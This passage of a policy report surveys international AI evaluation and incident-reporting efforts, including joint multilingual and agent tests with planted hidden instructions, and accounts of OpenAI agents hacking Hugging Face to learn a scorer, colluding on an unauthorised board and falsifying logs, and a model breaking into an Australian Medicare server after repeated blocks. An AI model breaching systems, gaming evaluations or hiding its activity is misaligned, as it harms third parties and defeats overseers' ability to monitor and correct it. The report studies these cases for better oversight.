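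Singapore tested two models in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Institutes translated the prompts or checked machine translations, and human graders decided which responses were acceptable. Another AI model graded the same responses so the institutes could see how far an AI judge could replace people. The second round of joint work also included cybersecurity tests.

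*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that graders accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. It does not specify which model was which. Safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, though the results stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. The models did worst when faced with attempts to get around their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

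The AI judge often disagreed with the human graders.

| Language | Responses on which the AI judge and the human graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The most common reason was that a response began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the sample needed. The AI judge accepted the response because of the warning, while the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

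Errors on this scale can affect which model looks safer. The two models' average scores were 11.4 points apart, and the weaker model could have scored higher if the judge's mistakes in Japanese had mostly favoured it. Mistakes that affected both models equally would not change the ranking, but a tester can find out whether they did only by asking people who read Japanese.

The human grades were imperfect too, since most languages had few graders, and some graders changed their minds when they saw a response again. The results in each language also came from a single run of the test. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese responses, found that some prompts made no sense under Canadian law. One treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. An institute reusing a foreign test therefore needs to check the test's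 legal assumptions as well as its translation.

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 79 tasks for each. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) explains that the institutes took most of the tasks from public benchmarks and wrote simulated tools, so that an agent could appear to send money or an email without doing so. The exercise dropped Cantonese and Malay from its list of languages and added Hindi.

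Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal data or send away the user's money. The agent failed if it obeyed those instructions or refused the user's original request. A third group left out important information or contained a risk that the user hadn't noticed. For example, a user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. The agent could pass by leaving out the password or asking what to do.

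This scoring prevents an agent from looking safe by refusing everything. But in the third group, an agent could also fail because it didn't know how to use a tool. A lower score in Telugu might then mean the agent was less competent in that language rather than more dangerous, and a regulator would respond differently to the two problems.

This time, people and two AI judges graded the agents. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Britain led the separate cybersecurity tests, which also looked at how changes to the instructions and bugs in the testing environment affected the results.

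### Who learns from a joint test

Countries can take part in a joint exercise without learning how to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, Japan in the second, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office in the third. The public reports don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

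Kenya's work became more demanding over time. In the language test, it graded and analysed Kiswahili responses. For the agent test, it also wrote ten fraud tasks, on topics such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. But Singapore ran these tasks, and the institutes scored them with Singapore's methods. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya gained a say in the test's content but not the means to repeat the test.

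Letting one institute run everything keeps conditions the same for every language and saves nine other institutes the expense of building their own platforms. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya, and the reports don't show whether either wanted a larger one. The arrangement becomes a problem when a new model comes out and Kenya wants to know how it handles fraud in Kiswahili. Kenya must then either ask Singapore to run the tasks again or find its own computing power and access to the model.

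Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models. They also want written terms that let participants keep using the tools after an exercise ends. The Network has already made some of this easier. Anyone can download the datasets from the language test through Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing software, though training people to use them would probably cost more than sharing them did.

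### The best-practice document

In February 2026 the Network published a list of testing practices its members agreed on, along with questions they had not settled (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). Members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first full guidance document. *Best Practice* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, is for outside evaluators who want to run existing automated tests.

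The guidance tells evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, and to check that the benchmark measures it. They should score all models in the same way. Giving every model the same instructions is fair for testing how models respond to a particular prompt, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to each model.

An evaluator who adapts the prompt can mistake luck for a real improvement. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate with each prompt is 50 per cent. The scores will vary by chance, and if they vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59 per cent. To prevent this, the guidance recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. The evaluator looks at two to five questions by hand, uses 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to improve the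 prompt, and reports only the score on the remaining 20 to 30 per cent.

With 100 questions, this leaves only about 25 for the final score, so a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. A small institute may still have to choose between a biased score and a very uncertain one.

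The document also tells evaluators to keep full records of what the model received and produced, to check AI judges against human ones, and to read unusual transcripts. A model may score high because it found the answers online, or low because the copy being tested was faulty. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The guidance doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model can notice a test without saying so.

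The NAAIMES document leaves out much of the testing that matters most for severe risks, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release.

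Members filled a few of these gaps with separate articles. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises them. Singapore wrote about testing complete AI systems rather than just the models inside them. France advised evaluators with little money to start with quick tests and to ask which decision the results would affect. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, favours sharing methods but keeping dangerous material secret, much as Thurnherr's tiers do. The Network plans to cover agents next.

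### Access, absent members and influence

The Network can't make a company hand over a model. Its first two exercises used models that anyone could download, and the third combined an open model with a closed one. Developers decide who may test their closed models and how closely. An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers can't examine how the model works inside, and one who depends on a company's permission may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings.

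Governments have obtained deeper access through separate agreements. The American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In September 2025, both companies described improvements that came from working with these institutes. American testers had found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let a skilled attacker take over the computer it was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. These accounts are evidence that government testing can make products safer, but they come from the companies and cover work by two countries with unusually good access.

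A similar effect would be much harder to trace to the Network's joint exercises. Their aim was to improve testing methods, and the reports on languages and agents leave out which model got which score, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer product. Developers could learn from the examples of failure, but others would know about any resulting changes only if the developers reported them.

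The best-practice document is too new to have had much influence on rules. It also draws heavily on a draft guide from NIST and notes that the EU's code of practice already requires valid and reproducible tests, so a later regulation that resembled it might have borrowed from either of those instead. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* passes the guidance on to Australian readers, which makes it easier to find but doesn't show that anybody follows it. Better evidence of influence would be a regulator citing it in a rule or an evaluator changing its methods because of it.

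**China.** China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, an alliance of existing bodies rather than a single government laboratory. Chinese research organisations launched it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It does not belong to the Network, although the Network has tested models in Mandarin twice.

China's absence matters more for unfinished research and for trust than for published methods, since Chinese evaluators can download the best-practice document like anyone else. The American institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and reported that they were much easier to hijack than American ones. Chinese officials would have more reason to accept such a finding if a Chinese institute had helped choose the tests and had also run them. A joint exercise on an open model would be an easy first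 step, because neither side would have to reveal a private model.

The United States was the Network's first chair. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on standards and national security. The administration also wanted the centre to oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise the following month.

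But it did not leave the Network, and its draft guide became the main basis for the best-practice document. The current American government and the EU may find measurement the easiest part of AI safety to agree on, since a better test doesn't commit anyone to a rule. But because that agreement is limited to measurement, the Network says little about how much risk is acceptable. Members would also struggle to plan long projects around a country whose participation can change with an election or a new minister.

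### A regional network in Southeast Asia

Countries with similar languages and problems may get more from a smaller group. As chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025, Malaysia promoted the idea of an ASEAN AI Safety Network, and ASEAN's leaders backed it at their summit that October. Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the larger Network. The 2025 language test included only one language spoken mainly in Southeast Asia, Malay, and the agent test included none.

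Tests in Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese would be very useful to ASEAN's members but much less so to most of the larger Network. Singapore organised some work of this kind in late 2024, when it brought together people from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, to look for cultural bias in AI models. A regional group could also collect examples of scams that criminals adapt from one neighbouring country to another.

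ASEAN usually decides by consensus and relies on voluntary guidance, so its network is unlikely to force companies to provide models or governments to act on results. Its members also differ greatly in wealth and technical skill. Singapore has the testing software and the experience, so the easiest arrangement would be for Singapore to run the tests while its neighbours translate and grade. That would produce useful results quickly but leave the other countries in much the same position as Kenya.

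## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Incident reports can reveal failures that joint tests miss, because a joint test finds only the failures its designers thought to look for. If a developer learns that its agents have escaped from a test environment, it can describe the escape with little effort, and every company that runs similar agents can check whether its own could do the same. But most of the harm from reporting falls on the developer, because customers, regulators and competitors read about its mistake. A developer that considers only its own interests may therefore stay silent, even if others would gain far more from the report than it would lose.

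Sharing incident records also raises fewer security concerns than sharing model weights or test questions. A rival gains little from learning that an agent ignored an access block, unless the record explains how to exploit an unfixed weakness.

### What the Hugging Face reports gave other developers

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

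METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds, citing Reuters, that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

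Each of these findings gives other developers something to check. They can look for places where their own "isolated" agents could leave messages for each other, and keep logs where agents can't edit them. The finding about motive is probably the most useful, because a developer that guarded only its answer keys would have protected the wrong target. Competitors could not have learned any of this from a bare announcement that OpenAI's agents had attacked a company.

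The reports came six weeks after the attack, and it is harder to tell what competitors did with them. OpenAI itself learned quickly from the attack, which led it to review its earlier training and evaluation runs. During that review, in August, it discovered the Australian breaches.

### What existing rules require

A reporting rule has to specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom, and how soon. The table compares California's SB 53, two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act, and three voluntary or public systems. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 and runs the incident monitor that produced the count of 7,900 incidents in 2024. A non-profit maintains the AI Incident Database, a public collection.

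| System | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The provider tells the authority in the country where it happened | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure |
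| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code of practice | The developer tells the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay", which the code turns into 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some kinds of deception by a model against its developer | The developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
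| OECD common framework | Actual harms, and events that could plausibly have caused them | Each country decides | None |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Software collects the articles | None |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near-harms in public reports | Anyone may submit a case, and editors review it | None |

None of these systems requires an authority that receives a report to pass it on to a country outside the EU. The AI Act comes closest, by requiring national authorities to tell the European Commission immediately about every serious incident. The Commission and member states are also allowed to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but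 SB 53 doesn't mention foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from the state's public-records law, so foreign regulators will have to rely on anonymised yearly summaries that start in 2027.

The public databases are open to every country, but they mostly contain incidents that journalists have already reported. The OECD's framework could be more useful, but only if governments collect incident records and agree to exchange them. Its 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the harm, the people affected and the system involved, would let an official in Seoul compare a Brazilian record with a Korean one.

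### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out the model's instructions.

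The agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government was angrier about how long it took to learn of the incident.

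| Delay | Length | Rule that could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 18 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, no later than 12 August | Up to 55 days | A duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline that covers unauthorised access even if nobody gets hurt |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A staffed contact point and a duty to pass reports on |

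A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI discovered the breach. The European and Californian deadlines both run from the moment a company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can't miss the deadline. OpenAI found the breach only by going back over "billions" of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Live monitoring might have caught it in June. The website blocked the agent several times before the agent got in, and software can flag a string of failed attempts followed by a success. Services Australia, which runs the site, could have spotted that pattern too.

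OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour deadline, like the one New York's RAISE Act will set from January 2027, would have required it to tell Australia by 15 August.

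But neither deadline would have applied, because the definitions exclude this case. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing OpenAI has described fits SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers. The EU's rules probably wouldn't have covered it either, since the model was not on the European market and the harm occurred in Australia. Some proposed rules would also miss it. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026), co-written by Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, calls for developers to report incidents that arise after deployment. OpenAI had not deployed this model, and the Hugging Face attack also happened during an evaluation.

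The report was also inaccurate, despite the extra weeks. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. This favours the EU's approach, which lets a provider send an incomplete first report and fill in the rest later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, came to the same view, telling an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

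OpenAI emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and staff first saw it on Friday afternoon. They confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Each government could avoid such delays by naming one office that answers at any hour and knows whom to call next.

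The three rules would work much better together than any one would alone. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week and reported it within three days, and an official had passed it on within another day, the prime minister's office would have known within 11 days instead of 93.

Australia's government set up a taskforce after the breach and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If it adopts California's definition of an incident, the new law will not cover the breach that prompted it.

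### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). They also established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Neither announcement defines what would count as an incident.

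The two governments have since added little detail about the channel. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

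Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)), but this is a separate matter from telling each other about accidents.

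Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A Chinese version of the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

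Triolo also pointed out that both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents to them. The United States has no such general federal law. SB 53 reports go to a state office, which may forward them to Washington, and the law leaves out many incidents that China would want to know about. If an American company took 84 days to disclose that its agent had entered a Chinese government website, American officials might be unable to tell Beijing about it until then, even with a direct line.

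The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might mistake the disruption for a deliberate attack. US officials could stop them from retaliating by promptly telling them that nobody had ordered it. They could do this without explaining how the agent worked, but other developers would need that explanation to prevent a repeat, and neither government has said it would share lessons with them or with third countries.

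### What aviation does differently

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The United States responded by creating a confidential system for reporting such near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes the reports in a database and alerts the authorities to urgent hazards. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. People have sent in more than two million reports.

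Under international rules, the country where an aircraft accident happens must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and each may send a representative to the investigation. The investigators aim to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. If they find a fault in the design, the country responsible for that design must send the required safety information to the countries where such aircraft are registered.

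Confidentiality and the waiver give people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. Flight recorders and official investigators establish what happened without relying on the airline's word, and compulsory notification spreads the lesson to other countries. It is hard to say how much each of these measures improved safety, because aircraft and pilot training improved over the same decades. But the TWA crash shows what can happen when a company does not share a warning with others.

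AI has only parts of such a system. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange some warnings, and MITRE, an American research organisation, runs a scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI incidents. AI has no equivalent of NASA, which receives many reports and has no power to punish. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack but had no legal right to demand OpenAI's records. The Australian government has ordered its own forensic investigation, and OpenAI is supplying technical information for it. No rule like aviation's obliges the United States, as the developer's home country, to take part in that investigation or to warn other governments whose websites might be at risk.

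Some lessons from AI incidents will be less useful to others than lessons from aircraft incidents. A faulty part tends to fail the same way on every aircraft that has it, but an AI agent may behave differently when someone repeats the same task, and its developer may replace the model within months. Reports about weaknesses in an agent's surroundings, such as unguarded message boards or editable logs, will probably stay useful longer than reports about one model's behavior.

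### Liability, vulnerabilities and inconsistent counts

A company that reports an incident may be handing evidence to a prosecutor. The Australian taskforce is considering whether OpenAI's breach was a criminal offence, and a lawyer could reasonably advise the next company to say as little as possible. Governments could follow aviation regulators, who reduce or waive penalties for prompt reports of unintended failures but keep them for concealment and recklessness. But one country can't protect a company from another country's courts. If the US promised OpenAI leniency and then forwarded its report to Australia, Australian prosecutors could still use it. Governments that want to exchange such reports would have to agree to limit how they use them.

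Reports can also expose weaknesses that attackers could exploit. This is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the owner of the affected system, who can't fix a weakness without knowing about it. OpenAI's framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, published on 16 September, puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", though OpenAI promises an initial notice as soon as possible. The framework came out six days after the email to Services Australia, and the six reports released with it did not appear to mention the breach.

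The owner of an affected system and the rest of the industry need different versions of an incident report. Services Australia had to know which page of its site accepted the agent's commands. Other developers would only need to know that an agent, after several refusals, got into a government server through a public page. That would be enough for them to search their own logs for similar behaviour, and an attacker would learn very little from it.

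Counts of AI incidents are too inconsistent to show whether the world is getting safer. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 233 documented incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's incident monitor counted about 34 times as many as the Index for 2024. The monitor gathers incidents automatically from the news, while the Index has relied on the AI Incident Database, whose editors review each case.

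Even with perfect records, editors would have to decide what counts as one incident. OpenAI's activity in Australia affected four agencies, so an editor could list it as one incident or four. The Hugging Face attack could count once, or once for each of the 700 agents. These choices would change the total, but not what other developers can learn from each case.

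## Scientific panels and intergovernmental bodies

Incident records, test results and research papers accumulate faster than any one government can read them. Scientific panels review them for many governments and report what experts agree on, while other groups of scientists identify which research should come next. This work does not oblige states to act, so governments have also created bodies where they can plan together, and researchers have proposed more powerful ones.

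### Two reports on the evidence

The International AI Safety Report began at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on its second full edition, published in February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in New Delhi. Five months later, a new United Nations panel of 40 experts published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to a United Nations release (2026).

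| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 | A General Assembly resolution of 2025 |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in seven fields, from economics to child safety |
| Who chooses the authors | The chair, whom the British government appointed | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them |
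| What governments do | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Vote on the members but not on the text |
| Route to policymakers | International AI summits | The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

The UN chose its authors much more publicly. More than 2,600 people applied, and the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it, although two Americans sit on the panel in a personal capacity.

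The United States has also pulled back from the other report. It supported the first edition but, according to *Time*, declined to back the second. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave the number of governments behind the first edition as 33, while Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) gave 29 for the second, a year later. Much of that gap probably comes from different ways of counting, since the higher figure seems to include the UN, the EU and the OECD.

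Neither group has to be unanimous. The UN panel's members affirm their broad agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point. Governments don't approve the wording of either report, whereas they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. That procedure takes days of negotiation and gives any government a chance to soften a finding it dislikes, but it also makes it harder for a government to claim later that it never accepted the science. Without that step, the AI panels can write faster and more freely, but governments can ignore them more easily.

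These groups need to publish quickly because AI capabilities can change substantially within a year. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ten days later. Both groups try to keep up by publishing shorter updates between their main reports.

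The UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report overlap most on severe risks, such as loss of control and AI-assisted biological weapons. The UN panel also covers jobs, schools, farming and culture, so it has less room for the technical detail that a testing institute would want. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and the International AI Safety Report likewise recommends no particular policy.

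A good survey of the research is close to a pure public good once it is published. All 193 UN members can read it, and it is most useful to those that could not have written it themselves. The UN panel believes most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

A panel can only summarise existing research. The United Nations panel found dozens of AI governance instruments in use around the world, but also found that their effects in practice are rarely measured. It could therefore do little more than report that the evidence is thin on which rules work, the question regulators would most like answered.

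### What scientists want to study next

The Singapore Consensus deals with which research would reduce the risks of AI, a question on which experts can disagree even when they agree about a risk. Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries for a day in April 2025, and more than 100 from 13 countries for two days in May 2026. Contributors to the second edition included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean testing institutes. Few other documents on AI safety have contributors from so many competing companies.

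Before the first meeting, a small committee drafted a text based on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other research agendas. Participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the committee revised it over several rounds until it contained only points of broad agreement. This is a good way to find common ground quickly, but anyone who wanted something quite different had to argue against an existing draft.

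In the first edition, Song and colleagues sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems after release. Research on how society can withstand AI failures was a short subsection of the third. Bengio and colleagues made it a fourth area in 2026, because growing misuse and accidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new area covers work such as patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

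Three other subjects became more urgent. Models that anyone can download, and whose safeguards users can remove, were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Some models could detect when they were being tested. Developers had begun to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so researchers need ways to check the supervising systems.

The second edition also has a companion report, which gives ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and interruptibility, which means people can stop it. Some of the principles come with established tools, but methods for managing many agents at once are still being researched. The Hugging Face attack tested both kinds of principle two months later.

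Both editions argue that rivals can share some safety advances because these give a company or country little competitive edge. Their examples are certain methods for verifying claims, risk management standards, and risk evaluations. They draw a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. The argument relies heavily on the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues.

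The claim became weaker between the two editions. In 2025 the areas of mutual interest were those in which developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". In 2026 they were those in which developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating", which removes an objection to sharing but doesn't supply a motive. A company that risks little by sharing a test may still not share it, because preparing the test for outsiders takes staff time and most of the benefit goes to others.

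The research agenda also includes work that would give a very large advantage to whoever completes it first. Bengio and colleagues write that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents, so the first company to resolve those doubts has good reason to keep its method secret. The argument for sharing applies better to durable ways of removing weapons knowledge from downloadable models, since few customers would pay extra for them.

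According to Bengio and colleagues, many recent incidents could have been prevented with existing methods. Developers had access to the knowledge but didn't use it. More sharing would not have helped in those cases, so Bengio and colleagues call for stronger incentives and accountability as well as more research.

The Consensus is rather long for a guide to spending. Its 2026 summary lists priorities in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to users' mental health, but does not rank the areas or estimate what any of them would cost. A ministry that can fund only one programme can learn from it which projects are considered worthwhile, but will have to decide for itself which to leave out.

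### A dialogue in Geneva and an organisation in Shanghai

Governments discussed the UN panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A second Dialogue will follow in New York in 2027, according to a UN statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The resolution that created the Dialogue gave it no power to make binding rules. Under the resolution, the co-chairs summarize the Geneva meeting, and governments try to agree on "common understandings" only after the New York meeting.

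The immediate outcome was therefore an exchange of views and proposals. Costa Rica's technology minister afterwards called for a duty to report AI incidents, for which governments would need a shared definition of an incident. The Dialogue would be a good place to develop one because every UN member takes part.

Ten days after the Geneva meeting began, 29 countries signed the agreement that created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, joined shortly afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. Any state may join. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, but the organisation was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote about it.

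The agreement's goal is for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's summary gives more detail on what the members will do.

| Type of work | What members would exchange |
|---|---|
| Building capacity | Policy experience, technology, training and joint research |
| Matching supply with demand | Industrial partnerships and open-source software |
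| Supporting the UN | Help with its existing goals for digital technology and development |

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds the harmonisation of technical standards. None of these accounts of the agreement mentions a duty to share test results, incident records or evidence of how a country's AI rules have worked.

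The Council could still use the policy exchanges to spread regulatory knowledge and include safety in the joint research. China has by far the most to offer, since most other members have little AI capability. Its clearest promise is access to technology, in line with its description of AI itself as an international public good.

That promise could work against safety if the technology spreads without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warned in July that some developers were about to release downloadable models whose scientific abilities could help with biological attacks, and that effective safeguards for such models do not yet exist. WAICO could reduce the danger by sharing models together with methods for filtering training data and removing dangerous knowledge.

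Outsiders suspect that China has other aims. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, places the new organisation within a race between the United States and China, partly over who writes the world's AI rules. SESEC considers it unclear whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The same suspicion would apply to a Western body that offered poorer countries free tools built around its own rules.

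### Proposals for stronger institutions

Researchers have proposed institutions that would do more than publish and hold meetings. The proposals differ in what these institutions would share and whom they would exclude.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compared several bodies that states could create. One of them, an "AI Safety Project", would bring together leading researchers from many countries and give them enough computing power and access to advanced models to study safety on a large scale. The proposal follows the example of CERN and ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor.

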